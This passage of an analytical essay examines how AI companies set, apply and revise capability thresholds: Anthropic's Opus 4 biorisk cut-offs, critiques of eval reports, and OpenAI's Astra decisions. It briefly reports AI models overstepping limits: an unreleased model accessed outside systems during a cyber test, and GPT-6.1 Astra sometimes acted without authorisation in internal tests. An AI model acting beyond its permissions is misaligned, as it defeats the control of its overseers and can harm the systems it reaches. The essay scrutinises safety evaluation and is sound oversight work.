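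The upper cut-off, a ratio of 5, was much less sensible because no model could have reached it. The comparison group averaged 25%, so even if every participant using the model had scored 100%, the ratio would have been only 4. Anthropic gave an alternative form of this cut-off, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the two averages, it was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

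The unit of measurement also affects whether a model exceeds a cut-off. Opus 4 improved the scores by 38 percentage points, well over the 25-point limit that Raman and colleagues proposed, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved them by 17.

Anthropic had cut-offs on several other biological tests as well:

| Test | Cut-off | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8 or less is acceptable; 5 or more adds significant risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
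| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out danger; above 80% indicates it | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | A workable design for at least one pathogen | Not reached | Not reached |

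Each test has its own cut-off, but the card gives no rule for combining them. Opus 4 exceeded the upper cut-off on one virology task and was far below the cut-off on weapons questions. Sonnet 4 scored higher than the experts on the image questions and in the uncertain middle zone on both virology tasks, yet Anthropic cleared it for the weaker ASL-2 safeguards. Anthropic relied partly on Deloitte's specialists, who questioned both models for three days without a fixed cut-off and found Sonnet 4 clearly less capable than Opus 4. The image questions could hardly have settled the decision, since an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already scored higher than the experts on them.

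*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of the decision as "precautionary and provisional". The company had required evidence that the model was safe, so an unclear result meant more safeguards. According to Anthropic's report, these included filters that check conversations as they happen, later monitoring, access controls and rewards for reporting jailbreaks. Opus 4 still went on sale on schedule, so caution had fairly little downside for the company.

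### What result would have changed the conclusion?

In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the AI Lab Watch blog, reviews the test reports of three companies and argues that the companies usually do not explain why their results indicate safety or what result would change their minds.

OpenAI reported four biological tests of its o3 model. It considered one test nearly exhausted because o3 did so well on it, and o3 matched or beat the experts it was compared with on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices but had not crossed the threshold. A reader cannot tell from the report what score would have put o3 over the threshold.

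Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key stages of making a weapon. It published scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it would be safe even if it were stronger.

For cyberattacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning level, which Google DeepMind sets below its threshold. Passing this level calls for preparation, not a halt. Stein-Perlman accepts that the cyber scores were low enough to suggest the model was not dangerous, but criticises the company for not saying what scores would have been too high. Later that year, Google DeepMind merged its cyber thresholds and removed their benchmarks, which made it harder to tell how close the next model was to a threshold.

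Anthropic published its cut-offs, but Stein-Perlman calls two of them absurd, the one for the planning trial and the one for the 33 questions on biological weapons. The impossible ratio of 5 is a good reason to agree with him about the planning trial. He also complains that Anthropic mostly did not say what its cut-offs meant or which tests the decision depended on.

One reader of his post defended high cut-offs, arguing that a model may beat experts on a test and still be of little use to an attacker, because current tests do not require it to remember things over a long project or learn as it goes. The argument is reasonable and fits the weak results from real laboratories. But a company that believes it should say so in its report and name the evidence that would show its models had overcome these limits. The same reader could not see why, on this view, Anthropic would treat only one of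 its two models as possibly dangerous.

Even a clear cut-off means little if the company can change how it calculates the score. Google DeepMind first gave a model one attempt at each task on a test of AI research and reported a score of about 0.15. It later allowed several attempts, and the score rose to about 0.72. If the cut-off had been between those values, the model would have scored below it with one attempt and above it with several. Stein-Perlman thinks several attempts are more realistic, because users can try again and choose the best result.

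Companies can also stop using a test once a model crosses its cut-off. Anthropic used a data-cleaning task to show that its models could not do software work that takes a person 2–8 hours. The cut-off was success in 20% of attempts. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts (33%) and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29 (28%). Anthropic then declared the test "saturated" and no longer valid for ruling out the ability. This may be correct, since one task is weak evidence about a whole range of work, but the evidence was equally weak before the models crossed the cut-off.

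Anthropic said in its Sonnet 3.7 report that LAB-Bench, a set of laboratory questions, was no longer valid for ruling out danger. Stein-Perlman points out that Anthropic included the test again in its Claude 4 report, where it said the models were below the cut-off and did not mention its earlier statement.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which applied to Opus 4, committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models if it could not provide the required safeguards. But the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor reached the same capability without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk.

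In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Unlike Google DeepMind and xAI, Anthropic published extensive reasons for its change, and Stelling and colleagues cite this as proof that companies can explain their revisions.

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." A model that crossed certain thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down, at great commercial cost, while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky does not believe the company made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments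 while its competitors raced ahead.

The Opus 4 trial shows how such pressure could work. The ratio of 2.53 was close enough to the cut-off of 2.8 that Anthropic could defend either conclusion. It chose the cautious one, which required a set of filters. If that conclusion had instead required Anthropic to stop training its next model, staff could have argued against it because the ratio was below the cut-off.

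Soon after the change, OpenAI benefited from a competitor's refusal. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes a dispute in which Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

Anthropic still used capability thresholds after the promise to pause was removed. It treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the higher one. Outsiders do not know what test result would count as crossing the higher threshold, a complaint thezvi made about the company's next models.

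### OpenAI's two Astra decisions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is stricter about Critical capability than about High. For a Critical model, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before deployment, whether or not it plans to release the model.

OpenAI applied this rule to GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that the unreleased model would reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. As with Opus 4, the developer took precautions without confirming that the model met the threshold.

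According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal cyber test, which added to the concern. On 18 August, OpenAI announced tighter limits on its models' network access and permissions, and confirmed that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. It also said it was rewriting its safety rules because they were out of date.

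On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model with Critical cyber capability, the highest rating in its framework, and began a limited release two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. The rating therefore led to restrictions on who could use certain features but did not prevent the model's release. The framework permits release at this level if OpenAI judges the remaining risk low enough.

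OpenAI treated GPT-6.1 Astra more severely. In September, it shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model sometimes did things it was not authorised to do in internal tests.

"Reliably" implies that OpenAI would have accepted some rate of failure. Even a model that exceeds its authority in only 1 of every 1,000 tasks would do so 1,000 times a day if people gave it a million tasks a day. To show with a 95% interval that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000, OpenAI would need about 3,700 test tasks without a failure. Unless it publishes the rate it required and the rate it measured, nobody outside the company can tell by how much GPT-6.1 Astra missed the standard, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra, released seven weeks after the decision became public, met the same standard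 or an easier one.

### Did the lines bind, or were they badly drawn?

Critics think companies changed their thresholds because the thresholds had started to get in the way. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that evaluators for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts". No company in the index received a grade above C+. xAI's missing thresholds fit this explanation well, since its newest model had just exceeded them. Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic also supports it.

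The companies can reply that many of the old cut-offs were wrong. A policy should not keep a ratio that no model can reach, or a test that an older, apparently harmless model has already passed. Stelling and colleagues found that a company using the best existing practices would still score only 39% for risk analysis, compared with 75% for governance. They suggest that companies could copy good governance from other industries, whereas good methods for setting AI thresholds may not exist yet. If so, frequent corrections to the cut-offs are likely.

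Both explanations can be true of the same change. A promise to stop work at a given capability is badly designed if it gives the people who measure that capability a strong reason not to find it, but they have that reason only because the promise binds the company.

How much a company must give up to respect a cut-off seems to affect whether it does so. Anthropic and OpenAI respected theirs when that meant adding a filter or restricting access, but Anthropic withdrew the promise that could have stopped its development altogether. GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception, because OpenAI gave up a planned flagship release even though no published cut-off required it to. These few cases cannot establish a rule, and outsiders do not hear about models that a company quietly decided not to build.

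The timing of a revision is weaker evidence than it looks, because when companies release flagship models as little as a month apart, almost any revision will fall close to a release. Stelling and colleagues therefore ask for change logs that give the reason for each revision. If the entries are dated and the old text stays available, readers can at least see whether a company identified a flaw before or after it learned how its new model had scored.

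The reason for changing a cut-off can also help show whether the change is trustworthy. Anthropic could have worked out from the internet group's average that a ratio of 5 was impossible, without looking at any result for Claude. A correction on those grounds would be easy to trust, especially as it would make the cut-off stricter. A company that raises a cut-off because its new model seems harmless despite a high score is relying on the judgement that the cut-off was supposed to check.

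Readers could learn more if companies applied both the old and the new cut-off to the same models. Suppose a company replaces a cut-off of 60% with one of 75% on a harder test. The change is probably technical if the company's last three models get the same verdict under both rules, but the company has much more to explain if the only verdict that changes is the one on the model awaiting release. The revisions that Stelling and colleagues tabulate all lowered a company's score, but the tables do not show how many other changes made a policy stricter, so readers cannot tell from them whether revisions usually weaken policies.

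A change log also has limits, because a company can write a plausible reason for a change that it made under commercial pressure. The argument about version 3 has continued despite Anthropic's published reasons. The law may even encourage vague policies. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own safety policy. A prosecutor can check a cut-off of 5% much more easily than a promise to keep risk "acceptable", so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to leave the number out.
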